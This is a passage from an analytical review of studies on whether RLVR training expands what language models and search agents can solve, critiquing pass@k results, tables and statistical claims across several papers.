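Yue and colleagues studied models that work alone, but an agent can also use tools and respond to what it finds. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends pass@k to pass@(k,T), where T is the number of times the agent may use a tool in each attempt. Some questions require several tool uses within one attempt, no matter how many attempts the agent gets. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent usually has to look up the director before it can search for their nationality.

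They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 1,000 steps of GRPO on 200 questions, with a tool that searched ten paragraphs per question. They trained a second copy with SFT on written demonstrations for the same questions. The table shows how many of 100 test problems of each type the models solved in 64 attempts. On the two types of search question, the models could search up to five times per attempt.

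| Type of problem | Before training | After SFT | After RLVR | Gained by RLVR | Lost by RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparisons, with two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions, where one search depends on another | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RLVR expanded what the agent could do, and that it did so only on questions with dependent searches. The results do not support the second claim, since the agent also gained five problems and lost one on the comparison questions after RLVR. The first claim is uncertain too, because if gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time. An earlier checkpoint of the same run solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than before training.

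RLVR also lowered the agent's single-attempt success rate on the bridge questions from 36.3% to 33.5%. Zhai and colleagues interpret this as the agent becoming less reliable but able to solve a wider range of questions, which would be the opposite of the usual result. But 64 failed attempts don't prove that the untrained agent would never solve a question, and its score was still rising with more attempts.

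The contrast with SFT is clearer. RLVR solved nine bridge questions that SFT did not, while SFT solved only one that RLVR did not. A gap at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. SFT also made the agent's searches much less varied, with an average of 14.7 different query sequences per question, compared with 40.1 before training and 45.5 after RLVR. The agent seems to have lost some of the search approaches it already had by learning to imitate one style.

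Zhai and colleagues claim that RLVR expanded the agent's ability, but their explanation is a form of reweighting. They argue that RLVR favoured search strategies the untrained agent already used if they were more likely to lead to correct answers. The trained agent's search queries were more predictable to the untrained model than its reasoning was, and the researchers infer that training mainly changed how the agent used the information it found. But queries often repeat names from the question, which could make them more predictable for any agent. When the researchers gave one model's search results to the other, accuracy stayed between 13.0% and 14.8%, a difference too small to show whether the searching or the use of the results had improved.

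### Which differences can be explained?

Training length alone does not predict whether a study finds new abilities. The table lists five tests from the shortest training run to the longest, although one training step can involve much more work than another.

| Test | Length of RLVR | Parts of the skill beforehand | Success beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining string operations (Qu) | 150 updates | Almost perfect | None of 150 test problems in 64 attempts, but 6 of 2,000 training problems for the model that improved | One model reached 47.6%; two stayed at zero |
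| Mathematics (*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*) | 600 steps | Mostly present | 27.5% in one attempt, ignoring format | Mainly better formatting |
| Bridge questions (Zhai and colleagues) | 1,000 steps | Mostly present | 77% in 64 attempts | Four more problems in 100, possibly by chance |
| ProRL | Over 2,000 steps | Varied by task | Varied by task | 36 questions gained, 163 lost |
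| Rewriting letters (Abdulsalam and colleagues) | Over 12,500 iterations | Single rules, often in chains | None of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts | Solved hard problems within 16 attempts |

The clearest new combinations appeared in the shortest and the longest runs. In both tests, the model knew the individual steps but almost never produced a complete solution. Qu calls such cases composition-limited. Where the model already succeeds fairly often, as on GSM8K, Qu expects amplification, with large gains in single attempts and small ones at large k. If the model doesn't know the steps, the case is acquisition-limited, and the model probably needs other training before RLVR can help.

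This classification explains why tests on familiar mathematics tend to support the reweighting view, while tests on artificial tasks tend to count against it. The two kinds of test start from different conditions, so both sets of results can be right. The classification also explains why making problems harder can either help or prevent the learning of new abilities. There is nothing new to find if the base model already solves a problem often, but training can't teach the model to solve a problem so hard that no attempt succeeds.

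The length of a training run still matters. Formatting changed within 50 steps in the mathematics experiment, while valid shortcuts took thousands of iterations to become common in the letter-rewriting task. A short run could therefore miss abilities that develop slowly. But longer training also gives a model more time to lose rare solutions, and ProRL's losses show that more steps do not guarantee that a model can solve a wider range of problems.

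The same kind of RLVR raised pass@256 for Qwen3-8B and lowered it for Llama, and neither length nor the presence of the parts clearly explains the difference. Qu describes work by Bansal and colleagues in which reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model improved results at large k, while SFT followed by reinforcement learning narrowed the model's range. The results from Cai and colleagues do not follow that pattern. Pass@256 fell on two benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction tuning, and rose on two for the heavily fine-tuned DeepSeek model.

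Researchers also risk fitting the categories to the results. Qu recommends measuring the separate skills and the rate of complete solutions before training, then predicting what RLVR will do. Most of these studies did not make such predictions. Listing the separate skills needed is also harder for a competition problem than for an artificial task. If a model seems to lack a skill, the test for that skill may be at fault.

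All of these comparisons require access to the model from before reinforcement learning. When a laboratory publishes only the trained model, or offers it only as a service, outsiders cannot tell whether RLVR created an ability, even if the model solves hard problems. The base model might already have solved the same problems, rarely or often. Publishing the base model would make the comparison possible, but without the pretraining data, outsiders still could not tell whether that data contained a similar solution.
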